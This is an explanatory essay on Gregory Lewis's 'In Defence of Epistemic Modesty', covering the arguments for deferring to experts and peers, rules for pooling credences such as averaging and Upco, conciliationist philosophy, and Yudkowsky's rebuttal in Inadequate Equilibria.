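# Gregory Lewis's "In Defence of Epistemic Modesty": the argument for deferring to experts and peers

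## What does the essay claim?

*In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, argues that people should put hardly any trust in their own judgement when others disagree with them. On almost every question, Lewis argues, you should believe what the people best placed to know would collectively conclude, and count your own view as only one among theirs. Lewis, who trained as a doctor, was then working on global catastrophic biological risks, such as pandemics far worse than any on record. He published the essay on 29 October 2017 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its members' money and time. He also posted it under the name Thrasymachus on LessWrong, a site for people who want to reason better.

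In the same weeks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, was posting *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book that argues the opposite. It is about when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts. MIRI (2017), the AI research institute where Yudkowsky worked, wrote in its 6 November newsletter that two chapters were online and the rest would follow within two weeks. The chapter "Against Modest Epistemology" went up on 14 November, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of LessWrong.

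### The mother and the bins

Lewis opens with a mother who thinks she can make easy money trading shares. She plans to start by shorting Google, or betting that its share price will fall. You could try to talk her out of it by discussing Google's earnings, its competitors, and why its current price looks about right. These are object-level reasons, meaning evidence and arguments about the claim itself.

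You could also argue against the plan without discussing Google's business. You might tell her that she will be betting against hedge funds with better data, more computers and the right training. You might cite research which finds that day traders seldom make much money, and add that the success stories on the internet leave out everyone who went bust. Or you might tell her that the whole family thinks the plan is a bad idea. In each case you place the mother in a group and estimate her chance of being right from facts about that group. This kind of estimate is an outside view, and Lewis calls relying on such considerations epistemic modesty ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief). The term has little to do with manners, so a shy, polite person who shorts Google against all this advice is immodest in Lewis's sense.

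The mother's case involves two different kinds of evidence. The research on day traders is a track record, while her family's alarm is an opinion about the specific trade she has in mind. A reader commenting under *In defence of epistemic modesty* pointed out that people can use a track record without deferring to anyone, since the mother could read the research alone and change her mind. Lewis includes both under modesty, but he states his thesis in terms of what other people believe.

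In the other, smaller opening case, you leave for work on Tuesday, sure that the rubbish collection is on Thursday, and see that all your neighbours have put their bins out. This is at least a reason to doubt your memory, and perhaps enough reason to go back and fetch your own bin. Your neighbours are your epistemic peers, meaning people as likely as you to be right on the question. An epistemic superior is someone more likely than you to be right.

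Whether someone is your peer or your superior depends on the question. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), your sister is your peer on the name of a town where the family once took a holiday, and a writer of several books on baseball history is your superior on who was the greatest player. Peers can differ in some respects, such as when one has more evidence and the other has more time to think, as long as the advantages roughly cancel out. By superiors, Lewis mostly means subject specialists. The expert class for a question is the group best placed to answer it, such as economists on whether to raise the minimum wage.

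### Two credences in one head

Lewis puts the argument in terms of credences, the probabilities people give to claims, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Suppose Adam looks at a tree's leaves and has a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak. Beatrice, his peer at identifying trees, has a credence of 0.4. If Adam averages the two credences, he gets 0.6. He can then truthfully report both his impression, the credence he reaches from the arguments alone, which is still 0.8, and his all-things-considered credence, which also takes into account what peers and superiors think and is now 0.6.

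Lewis called the lower-level number "credence by my lights". Commenters under *In defence of epistemic modesty* suggested "impression", which Lewis agreed worked very well. One commenter compared the gap between the two numbers to an optical illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, even after you have measured both and know they are equal. Similarly, Adam may continue to find the leaves persuasive evidence that the tree is an oak, because modesty only governs the number he should bet on.

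### The thesis

Lewis defends strong modesty, the view that "in virtually all cases" the balance of what your peers and superiors believe should dominate your final credence. Your own conviction counts in that balance only as much as one peer's.

A plain average shows how strong it is. If you have *n* peers on a question, and *c*₀ is your impression while *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are theirs, then

all-things-considered credence = (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) / (*n* + 1)

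and your own impression has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). With one peer that is a half, which gives Adam his 0.6. Give Adam nine peers who all stand at 0.4 and he should end at 0.44. If he then notices something about the bark that lifts his impression from 0.8 to 0.9, his all-things-considered credence creeps up to 0.45. Lewis treats the plain average as an approximation to some better rule, but expects the better rule to give much the same results. Superiors get more weight than peers, so on a question with a real expert class a layperson's share shrinks towards nothing.

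Lewis also argues that your all-things-considered judgement should be whatever an idealised consensus of experts implies, regardless of your own convictions. You are trying to estimate the credence of an ideal observer, an imagined thinker with full information and perfect judgement. The opinions of actual experts are evidence of that credence, but a simple headcount is not enough. If you know that one camp of experts has a bias, you correct for it before you count them. If the experts are split and you cannot tell which camp has the better judgement, you should have little confidence in any answer, even after months of private reading.

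Lewis separates modesty in theory, the claim that facts about who believes what should in principle affect your credences, from modesty in practice, the claim that you should actually use such facts when you make up your mind. Someone might accept the first claim and reject the second, because they grant that a perfectly weighted average of informed opinion would be more accurate than their own view, but think that finding out who is informed, who is biased and who copied whom takes so much judgement that they would do better to spend the time studying the question.

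Strong modesty covers both theory and practice, and Lewis thinks most of the dispute is about practice. There he sets himself the hard test of showing that strong modesty does better than even slightly weaker forms of modesty, in cases chosen to be difficult for it. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* doubted that Lewis and Yudkowsky disagreed about ideal reasoning at all. The commenter thought they differed over how hard it is to spot a failing institution, how well people can judge their own reliability, and whose track record is better. Lewis replied that these were the main sources of disagreement.

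### How weaker forms differ

The example of the bins shows only that other people's opinions are some evidence, which almost nobody denies. It does not establish strong modesty. The same is true of Lewis's example of the coagulation cascade, the chain of reactions that makes blood clot. If it seems to you that the cascade could not have evolved, the near-unanimity of biologists about evolution counts against your impression. You could accept that and still give your own reading of the evidence more weight than anyone else's.

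Lewis places the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view between this minimum and strong modesty. In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), Beckstead advises people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls the combined reasoning standards of such people "elite common sense", and suggests the top tenth of those with an Ivy League education or its equivalent as a rough guide to who they are. If you know nothing unusual about a question, you take their view as your prior, the probability you start from before the evidence comes in. As you learn more, you may move away from their view, but only in ways they would endorse.

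Beckstead imagines the world's smartest creationist debating an ordinary high school student who accepts evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, because they should go by the spread of opinion among the most trustworthy people. Failing to answer a clever opponent is only weak evidence against evolution. In the terms of the oak tree example, the student's impression may change a lot during the debate, but their all-things-considered credence should barely move.

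Lewis's view is stronger than Beckstead's, though they differ more over scope than over new evidence. Beckstead lets you depart from elite opinion if you think the elite would agree with you once they saw your evidence. Similarly, Lewis tells people with private evidence to forecast how the experts would respond to it, with a discount for wishful thinking. But Beckstead offers only rough guidelines and is open to restricting where they apply. He suspects they are weakest where defying conventional wisdom has a large upside and little downside, and you will soon find out whether you were right. Lewis wants deference on nearly everything, as a matter of principle as well as policy.

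### The debate in philosophy

Lewis notes that much of his argument follows an existing debate among philosophers. Conciliationists hold that learning that a peer disagrees should move your credence towards theirs. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. You calculate in your head that each share is $43, but a friend with an equally good record at this gets $45. Neither of you is drunker or more tired than the other, so Christensen concludes that you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, which says that when you discover a disagreement, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given before thinking the issue through. For a peer, that is 50%. Steadfast views instead allow you to keep your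 credence when a peer disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2005 argument for this by Thomas Kelly. He argued that a competent peer's belief is evidence that the shared evidence is good evidence for the claim, but that treating it as further evidence for the claim itself would count the same evidence twice. Lewis is at the far conciliatory end of this debate. Elga lists it as an unwelcome consequence of the equal weight view that, with 99 peers, your own careful thinking counts for only a hundredth of the total, but Lewis adopts this consequence as his thesis.

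### Two claims in one

John Halstead, a researcher with a background in philosophy, pointed out in a comment on the Forum that the thesis combines two claims that Lewis does not always separate. The first is that you should give your peers' credences the same weight as your own on every question where they are your peers. The second is that most people, including effective altruists, have peers and superiors on the questions that matter in practice, and can reliably tell who they are.

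In the formula above, the claim about weight is that your own view gets 1/(*n* + 1), and the claim about the world is that *n* is large. The fraction requires much deference only if *n* is large. A man who believes that nobody else thinks clearly about monetary policy can accept that every peer deserves equal weight and still keep a weight of 1 for himself, because he thinks he has no peers and sets *n* at zero. Halstead made the same point about effective altruists as a group. If they had no peers or superiors, they should ignore everyone else, which would be consistent with conciliationism but would look immodest.

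Even someone with no inflated view of their own judgment can count another person as a peer and still dismiss their disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who believes that global warming is happening and thinks that Taylor, an acquaintance, is just as likely to judge the matter correctly. Asked what they would conclude if Taylor denied it, this person says they would be over 95% sure that Taylor was wrong. Someone who thought about everybody this way could have thousands of peers and never change their mind. Strong modesty therefore needs a stricter definition of peers, as people you would still rate as equally likely to be right supposing they disagreed with you.

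The philosophical case for equal weight does not support this half of the thesis. Elga divides the problem much as Halstead does, into how good an advisor's judgement is and what to do with the advisor's opinion once you have rated it. Elga gives no substantive answer on how to rate advisors, calling the matter huge, difficult and different for each field. Lewis therefore has to supply his own. He observes that on human nutrition, voting rules, the minimum wage, consciousness and nearly any other non-trivial topic, you can usually find a fairly large group of very smart people who have studied it for years and who publish what they think.

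That seems right about the existence of superiors, but identifying them, or identifying peers, is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that exact peers are rare, if they exist at all, and that in most disagreements people have little idea who is better placed. If you and a neighbour disagree about whether property taxes will rise next year, you probably don't know how closely she follows local politics. Halstead thought that if you cannot reliably identify your peers, you should give a good deal of attention to your own assessment of the issue.

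The encyclopedia article contains a reply to that. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell who is heavier and have to make a decision that depends on it, you will decide as if they did. Disagreement plausibly works the same way, since not knowing where your neighbour ranks gives you no reason to rank yourself above her. If so, doubts about who counts as a peer don't by themselves excuse anyone from deferring. To accept the equal weight view and still defer to nobody, you need a positive reason to think you are better placed than the people who disagree with you.

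## Why should your own view count for no more than one peer's?

Lewis's case for equal weight starts with Adam, Beatrice and their oak tree. They have argued about it for so long that each knows all the other's reasons, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Oliver, an outsider, knows nothing about the tree except these two credences and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. Lewis thinks Oliver should settle on 0.6, because he has no reason to favour either of them. If they had the same argument over ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging their credences every time than by leaning towards Adam or Beatrice.

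Lewis argues that Adam should do the same, since he also knows that Beatrice is his peer. The shape of the leaves persuades him but not her, neither understands the other's reaction, and they are equally likely to be missing something. The right credence on a given body of evidence shouldn't depend on which person is assessing it.

Even if Adam is usually right about trees, that gives him no reason to favour his own view once a peer disagrees. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) shows why with a case in which two copy-editors count the mistakes in the same articles. They agree and are right on 80% of the articles, agree and are wrong on 10%, and disagree on the last 10%, where each is right half the time. Each editor is therefore right 85% of the time. But once they find that they disagree about an article, they know it belongs to the last 10%, where each has only an even chance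 of being right.

The philosopher David Enoch objects that nobody can look at their own beliefs from Oliver's position. As Adam sees it, the tree is an oak and Beatrice thinks it isn't, so he may lower his opinion of both their abilities, but of hers more. Justin replies that this uses the disagreement twice, as a sign that Adam may have made a mistake and as proof that Beatrice did. Adam Elga gave an earlier argument against favouring yourself. If you could be 70% confident of being right in every dispute with a peer, then after many disputes you could conclude that you had the better record, without anyone checking an answer. Enoch accepts this consequence because he thinks the alternative is to stop trusting your own mind at all.

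### Counting your own reasons twice

Lewis argues that 0.6 is the right answer for Adam as well as for Oliver, because Adam's 0.8 already summarizes everything he knows about the leaves and has already gone into the 0.6. If Adam tries to add that knowledge again by averaging the 0.6 with his 0.8, he gets 0.7, which is the same as giving his impression 75% of the weight and Beatrice's 25%.

Suppose each impression is an estimate of the credence that the evidence really supports. Suppose also that the two estimates are unbiased, that their errors are independent, and that each has an error variance (average squared error) of *s*². If Adam gives his own estimate a weight of *w*, the error variance of the result is

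(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) × *s*²

With equal weights this is 0.5*s*². With the 75/25 split it is 0.625*s*², a quarter more. If Adam ignores Beatrice it is *s*², so even a lopsided compromise is much better than none. Adam and Beatrice are looking at the same leaves, so their errors may well be correlated. Correlation would make the compromise less useful, but the best split would still be 50/50.

The calculation assumes that Adam and Beatrice are peers. A 75/25 split would be right if Beatrice's error variance were three times Adam's. So Adam can give his own view extra weight if he has reason to think he is the better judge of trees, but his enthusiasm about these particular leaves is not such a reason.

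Lewis adds an argument from betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the tree is an oak. Beatrice would sell one for 45p and Adam would buy one for 75p, so Oliver can buy from her, sell to him and make 30p whatever the tree turns out to be. This gives Adam and Beatrice a reason to agree on a probability, but any shared probability would end Oliver's profit, so the case for meeting in the middle comes from the symmetry between them.

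### From two people to a crowd

Scientists with a poor thermometer take several readings and average them. Lewis treats brains as poor instruments too, and cites the game of guessing how many sweets are in a jar, where the average usually beats all or almost all of the individual guesses. If the guesses scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of *s*, the typical error of the average of *n* guesses is *s*/√*n*. With 10 people, this is about a third of one person's typical error, and with 100 people it is a tenth.

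This requires the errors to be independent, which is a reasonable assumption about strangers guessing at a jar and a poor one about economists who trained in the same departments. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average becomes

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With *r* = 0.25, expanding a group from 10 people to 100 only reduces its typical error from 0.57*s* to 0.51*s*, which is about the error of a group of four independent people. No group, however large, can get below 0.5*s*.

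Correlation weakens the crowd argument less than this might suggest. If everyone's errors are correlated to the same degree, equal weights are still best, and your own view should still count as one among a hundred, though you should be less confident in the result. Equal weights stop being best when some people's errors are more correlated than others', for instance because they copied each other's opinions.

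### Superiors and the ideal observer

When one person is the better judge, Lewis moves the meeting point towards their view in proportion to how much better they are. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. Someone whose typical error is a tenth of yours should get a hundred times your weight, which leaves you with about 1%. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, where checking the sundial after reading the clock adds effectively no information about the time.

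The same arithmetic applies to the world's leading expert, who Lewis thinks should also defer a little to lesser experts. If the leader's typical error is half that of each of 12 colleagues, the leader's view gets 4 times the weight of any one colleague's, but only 4/16 of the total. The leader should therefore give three quarters of the weight to the colleagues' views.

Lewis ties these cases together with the ideal observer, whose credence everyone is trying to estimate. In a fable he calls the epistemic fall, a population of ideal observers goes to bed with the same correct credence. Overnight they lose information and reasoning ability and pick up biases, each to a different degree. They wake with different credences and no memory of the original one. The problem is how they could work out what it was.

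If the members of the population are all about equally impaired and their credences are evenly spread, their best guess is the middle, after correcting for any visible bias. But if the less impaired tend to have higher credences, the population should extend the trend. Suppose the worst judges average 0.5, the middling ones 0.6 and the best 0.7. The original credence was then probably above 0.7. So by Lewis's own account, averaging people's opinions can miss the right answer, because that answer can lie outside the range of opinions they hold.

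### Do opinions scatter around the right answer?

In the fable, everyone starts from the correct credence and drifts away in different directions, so the opinions end up centred on the truth. Lewis's argument depends on this assumption, and a commenter on LessWrong saw it as the foundation of the whole essay. The commenter granted that modesty follows if opinions are centred on the ideal observer's credence, but thought Lewis had said little about why you should expect them to be.

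Pooling opinions amplifies individuals' tendency to be right or wrong. As Daoust explains in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Condorcet's jury theorem applies to equally reliable voters who choose between two answers. If each is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently, the majority is more reliable than any single voter. With 99 jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

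Lewis deals with bias in a footnote. Suppose something inflates Adam's credence from 0.4 to 0.8. If Adam knows this, he can correct for it. If only Beatrice or Oliver knows, they can adjust Adam's credence back to 0.4 and treat that as their peer's view. If nobody knows, Beatrice is closer to the truth and Oliver would have done best to side with her, but only by luck, because without evidence of bias Adam is as likely as Beatrice to be the one whose credence is inflated.

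This is a good answer to the worry that one peer is biased and the other isn't, but it doesn't help with a bias that everyone shares. If Adam and Beatrice both learned their trees from a book that made them 0.2 too confident about oaks, their average will also be 0.2 too high, and asking a hundred more readers of the book won't correct it. Adam still has no reason to go back to 0.8, since he read the book too. An unknown shared bias makes the group's answer less trustworthy without making yours any better. To give your own view more weight than a peer's, you need evidence that the others have a bias you lack. The commenter thought that people who reject a consensus usually believe they have such evidence, because they look for the questions on which the larger group is most likely to be wrong.

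### Is averaging the right rule?

Lewis concedes in another footnote that straight averaging "doesn't quite work" as a rule for peers, but promises that a better rule would give much the same results. He cites a theorem of Robert Aumann's that lends some support to his argument that Adam and Beatrice should end up with the same credence. Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must have the same credence if their current credences are common knowledge between them. That shared credence need not be halfway between the credences they held before they compared views.

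Lewis quotes an example from the cryptographer Hal Finney in which splitting the difference is clearly wrong. Someone flips two coins out of sight, shows you one and shows a friend the other. Both are heads. You each report a probability of 1/2 that both coins are heads, and averaging leaves you both at 1/2. But if your friend had seen tails, they would have reported 0. You can therefore infer that their coin is heads, they can infer the same about yours, and you should both move to 1. Lewis treats this as a degenerate case, because each person can work out exactly what the other saw from their report. Less extreme versions are common, because a peer's credence often reflects some evidence that you don't have.

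Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule for such cases that they call Upco. Two people with credences *p* and *q* should both move to

*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

This amounts to multiplying their odds. Adam's credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and Beatrice's 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. The product is 8 to 3, which is a credence of about 0.73.

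Averaging has several faults that Upco avoids. If Adam averages with Beatrice and then with a third peer at 0.2, he ends at 0.4, but if he meets them in the opposite order he ends at 0.45. Upco gives 0.4 either way. (Adam could also fix the problem by remembering everyone's original credence and averaging them all at once.) Averaging also can never take you beyond the most confident person in the group. Suppose you have a credence of 0.8, and a friend with entirely separate evidence has 0.7. Averaging lowers your credence to 0.75, although your friend's evidence also favours the claim, while Upco raises it to 0.90. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. They offer Upco as a convenient approximation to full Bayesian updating, because full updating requires you to have views in advance about how likely each peer is to report each credence.

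*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on an earlier result that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. That makes sense only if their evidence is new to you. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the exact conditions. Both credences must be well calibrated, both people must start from the same prior, and their evidence must be independent both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. The prior must also be 1/2, because otherwise Upco counts it twice. To correct for a different prior π, you multiply the combined odds by (1 − π)/π.

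The correction can be large. If only a fifth of the trees in the wood are oaks, Beatrice's 0.4 is double the starting figure, so her evidence also favours an oak, although the two seemed to disagree. Their combined credence should then be 0.91, higher than either one's own. Finney's coins break a different condition, because the two observations aren't independent given that at least one coin is tails. Upco gives 1/2 there, and correcting for the prior of 1/4 raises this only to 3/4, still short of 1.

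Adam and Beatrice, however, have the same evidence, because they have told each other everything. Multiplying their odds would count the leaves twice, which is the mistake Lewis warns against. Plain averaging has a better justification here than Lewis gives it. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right when one of two readings applies and each is weighted by its probability. If one of the pair has read the leaves correctly and Oliver thinks it equally likely to be either, his credence should be 0.6. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 0.62, so Lewis's claim that a better rule would give much the same result is true for the case he started with.

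Lewis's argument is weaker when Adam and Beatrice never talk and only hear each other's credences. Lewis says they should still meet in the middle, since neither has reason to think they know more than the other. But this symmetry only requires them to treat the two credences alike, and Upco does that too. Easwaran and colleagues also doubt that anyone can say clearly when two people have the same evidence. They imagine two experts at sexing chicks who look at the same bird and reach credences of 0.7 and 0.9 without being able to explain why. The experts may be responding to different cues, in which case they have separate evidence.

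A commenter on the Forum who preferred Upco to averaging thought it also led to a version of strong modesty. The commenter argued that other people's views should dominate yours whenever the product of their odds is larger than your own odds, and that strong modesty follows if this is almost always true. The table keeps Adam's credence at 0.8 and varies his peers.

| Peers' credences | Adam's result by averaging | Adam's result by Upco |
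|---|---|---|
| One at 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Nine at 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Four at 0.6 and four at 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Peers who mostly agree with each other outweigh Adam even more under Upco than under averaging. But his own evidence keeps its full force under Upco, however many peers he has. With nine peers at 0.4, the evidence from the bark, which barely moved him under averaging, takes him from 0.09 to 0.19. When his peers are evenly split, their views cancel out and his own stays the same. Lewis says instead that you should have little confidence in any answer when experts are split. His advice is still right if the experts have all read the same literature, since their odds shouldn't then be multiplied. Upco still gives each person equal weight, but whether your own view hardly matters depends on how much of the evidence is shared.

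### Should a modest person reject modesty?

Lewis admits that conciliatory views are in the minority both among epistemologists and among his more intelligent friends. A modest person should defer to such people, and so should apparently give up modesty.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, considers what happens when you split the difference with a peer over conciliation itself. Connie is 99% sure that peers should conciliate, and her peer Steadman is equally sure that they shouldn't. Connie conciliates and drops to about 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99%, so she moves up to about 75%. That makes conciliation look likely again, so she comes down to about 62%, and she keeps adjusting until she settles near two-thirds. Christensen finds this odd, because the more weight Connie gives to conciliation, the less she ends up believing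 in it.

*How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga 2010) raises a more serious problem, which can be applied to the oak tree example. Modesty requires Adam to have a credence of 0.6. He then learns that most epistemologists reject modesty, so modesty requires him to doubt modesty itself. But if he doubts it, he should presumably move some way back towards 0.8, which violates modesty. The rule therefore has incompatible requirements. Elga concludes that unrestricted conciliatory views "stand refuted".

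Lewis offers several replies to the objection that modesty runs into trouble when applied to itself. One is that steadfast philosophers may only mean that you are within your rights to hold firm, and would agree that conciliating is more accurate. He concedes that this reply is limited, since a modest person should also defer about whether accuracy is all that matters. In a footnote he says that the objection bears on whether you should believe in modesty, not on whether modesty is true. His main reply is that other theories share the problem, including theories of moral uncertainty, Bayesian theories of belief and milder forms of conciliation. A theory that tells you to ignore all disagreement avoids it, but also tells you to ignore disagreement that is good evidence, as in the example of your neighbours' bins. He settles for being modest about everything except modesty itself, which he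 calls inelegant.

Elga makes the same exemption and thinks it is principled. He imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* rates toasters rigorously but always ranks itself as the best consumer magazine. The exception isn't arbitrary, because a magazine that recommended a rival's ratings over its own would give inconsistent advice about toasters. Similarly, any fundamental rule for forming beliefs has to imply that it is the right rule to follow.

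Christensen grants this but still finds the exemption hard to accept. People arrive at a theory of disagreement through the same fallible thinking they use on any other philosophical problem. If many better philosophers reject the theory, its defender would have to claim to be specially immune from error, or else be certain of having got lucky. This is especially awkward for Lewis, who tells amateurs not to trust their own judgment over that of a field of specialists.

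Christensen's own answer begins by noting that the objection would also rule out a principle nobody wants to give up: if you have thought about a hard question for ten minutes, and many smarter people have independently studied it at length and all disagree with you, you should become less confident. He suggests that two ideals of rationality are both correct but sometimes conflict. You should take evidence of your own mistakes seriously, and your beliefs should fit your views about which beliefs are rational. Someone with good evidence against a correct theory of disagreement can't fully satisfy both. This answer preserves modesty but gives up on a tidy theory of rational belief.

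Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, extends the objection to every possible defence, arguing that peers will almost certainly dispute at least one of its premises and so undermine it too. Justin replies that this doesn't follow if you work with credences. If most peers are fairly confident in a conciliatory rule and a few firmly reject it, their average credence can still be high. For example, eight philosophers at 0.8 and two at 0.1 average 0.66.

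That could rescue a conciliatory view that most epistemologists found plausible. It helps Lewis little, because he says conciliatory views are in the minority and he defends an especially strong one. An average of expert credences would therefore probably give strong modesty a credence below one half. Lewis accepts that a good solution to the problem might rule out strong modesty in favour of something in between.

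## When may you disagree with the experts?

In practice, Lewis's rule is to believe what the expert class agrees on and to stay unsure when it is split. People who break this rule usually have an explanation of why it doesn't apply to them. *In defence of epistemic modesty* examines four common explanations and rejects them all.

### Four excuses

Lewis argues that studying a subject doesn't entitle you to take sides when its experts are divided. He imagines someone who knows that economists disagree widely about macroeconomics but is confident in neo-Keynesianism after months of careful reading. An outsider sees that people who have worked on these questions for years are still divided, and would hardly change their mind on hearing that one more person, with a few months' reading, had joined one of the camps. Lewis concludes that it shouldn't change your mind either if you are that person.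 Being an expert doesn't help much more, because an economist who disagrees with most other economists is still only one economist, and Lewis expects the majority to be right more often than the dissenters.

Other people disagree with the experts because they think they have an argument that settles the matter. Lewis grants that amateurs sometimes spot a decisive point that the experts have failed to appreciate, but he thinks they far more often overrate a point that the experts know well. For example, students in an introductory economics class learn that a minimum wage can hurt low-paid workers, because a firm that has to pay someone more than their work is worth will dismiss them, and both sides lose. Lewis cites a poll of 38 American economists, who were fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage would cost low-skilled workers their jobs and leaned towards supporting it overall. All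 38 presumably know the introductory argument, and they probably also know other things that the student doesn't.

You might instead argue that the supposed experts are biased or have a bad record. Lewis notes that most crackpots also have a story about why the mainstream ignores them, and he asks, "How are you better?" Economists may be poor at prediction, but unless you are better at it, this only removes one of their advantages, and they still know more economics than you do. Political bias may distort their work, but amateurs have political biases too. Even a bias that affects only the experts may leave them ahead of you. Drug companies want evidence that their products work, but that evidence is easier to get when a product works, so their studies still lean towards the truth. And if you do discredit one group, another may take its place. Someone who shows that professional philosophers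 are hopeless on consciousness still has to consider the views of intelligent people outside universities who think a lot about it.

Finally, you might have private evidence, such as new data or a new insight. Lewis accepts that somebody has to learn each thing first. But the experts may already know about your evidence and consider it too weak to discuss, or it may be in a paper you haven't read. He recommends publishing it to find out. If the experts adopt your view, the evidence was as strong as you thought. If they change their minds only a little, you should think less of the evidence, and you have also learned something about how far to trust yourself next time. Lewis passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic could bet on the result by hiring an expert to read the contrarian's work. Whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction pays the fee.

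This test only works if the experts respond to good evidence, which a contrarian may doubt. Lewis thinks that contrarians who doubt it are usually falling back on a self-serving story about biased experts.

### Where there is nobody to defer to

Lewis allows some exceptions. You don't need to consult anyone about whether your desk is yellow. Modesty also helps little with personal tastes and circumstances. If Adam works best to Bach and Beatrice to Beethoven, they would gain nothing by compromising on Mozart, and each is the leading authority on what works for them. Lewis would even believe someone who said a diet had cured their back pain, but not if they also said that doctors know nothing about backs.

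A commenter under *In defence of epistemic modesty* thought this exception covers more cases than it seems to, because expert advice often includes a hidden preference. British guidelines advise men to drink no more than about 14 units of alcohol a week. Experts know more than you about what alcohol does to the body, but the limit also depends on how much risk the pleasure of drinking is worth, and someone who loves wine may accept more. This is a fair point, and a modest person can accept it by deferring to experts about the risk and deciding for themselves whether the pleasure is worth it.

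The other exception is for questions that almost nobody has studied. Lewis thought he might be the world's leading expert on one such question, how much healthy life a doctor saves over a career. He still checked his low estimate against the view, held by experts in a neighbouring field, that medical practice played only a minor part in improving human health. He also imagined a crowd at least as reasonable as himself examining his methods, and lowered his confidence because he expected some of them to be sceptical. He says these exceptions together cover a very small minority of the topics he has views on.

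### Yudkowsky's case for trusting yourself

Yudkowsky thinks the exceptions are more common. In *Inadequate Equilibria* he argues that institutions often fail in predictable ways, because the people in them respond to incentives that have little to do with finding the right answer. For instance, academics who must publish often to keep their jobs can't take on risky long-term research. So a group of intelligent people can get bad results, and you can notice this without thinking you are cleverer than they are.

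One of Yudkowsky's main examples is the Bank of Japan, whose policy he judged mistaken. He followed the dispute for a while and sided with Scott Sumner, an economist whose position many other economists shared, rather than working out a better policy himself. Yudkowsky thinks picking the right side in an existing dispute is much easier than making a discovery. He expects most people to improve on the world's knowledge of a subject at most twice in their lives, after years of work. About once a year, they might combine other people's unorthodox ideas into something that works for them, such as a treatment for winter depression, but they can take sides between experts much more often. Lewis would tell an amateur in Yudkowsky's position to stay undecided.

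Yudkowsky also objects to the way modest people estimate their own reliability, because probability theory requires you to use all the evidence you have. If you have studied common errors of judgement, practised avoiding them and seen the practice work, you should take that into account. You should also take into account evidence against yourself. Yudkowsky once spent two months writing a lesson that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him not to write, and the lesson failed. Afterwards he was reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons.

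The usual reply is that a crackpot would also claim to have a superior way of thinking. Yudkowsky believes that this reply depends on a principle he calls Rule M, for modesty. Among people who believe their own way of thinking is better than average, some trust the Bible and others trust Bayes's rule, and most think they are unlike the rest. Under Rule M, each of them must assume that they have the average error rate of this whole group, and may not consider the error rate of the narrower group they belong to.

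Yudkowsky argues that Rule M leads to absurd results. People who are dreaming often believe that they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe this occur in dreams, Rule M implies a one in three chance that you are dreaming now. Under Rule M, you can't object that the page in front of you looks unusually detailed, because a dreamer could say the same. But you do have that evidence. Suppose that an experience as detailed as yours is a thousand times more likely when people are awake. Then your odds of being awake rise from 2:1 to 2,000:1. A dreamer might get this calculation wrong, but that doesn't give someone who is awake a reason to avoid it.

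Lewis does not hold Rule M, since he tells people to weigh one another by knowledge, intelligence, judgement and track record, all of which the rule would have them ignore. He says that a good record of outperforming the experts would be a good answer to "How are you better?" He comes closest to Rule M when he points out that crackpots also have stories about biased experts, and that most mavericks with supposedly new evidence are wrong. Those are reasonable starting points, but some stories about failing institutions are much better than others, so it matters whether people can tell which ones.

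### Contrarians as venture capitalists

In the Forum comments, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to two claims. The first is that expert groups are wrong often enough for a reasonable outsider to beat them in a fair number of cases. The second is that the outsider can reliably identify those cases. Lewis thinks modesty is the better policy if either claim is false.

Lewis doubts that experts fail so often. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine by itself. An amateur who tried to fill that apparent gap could need a lot of work to catch up with the few health researchers who do know about nicotine. Many published findings in psychology have failed to replicate, but Lewis thinks a published finding was still more likely to be true than a hypothesis picked at random.

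Lewis also doubts that outsiders can spot when experts are failing. He thinks that many more mavericks were wrong than right, although people like to name the ones who were vindicated after experts ridiculed them. He admits that modest people can be slow to reach the right view, and that this does great harm when the issue is something like recognising the horror of slavery. But he argues that they also avoid being swept up in mistaken moral enthusiasms, which he thinks are more common than justified ones.

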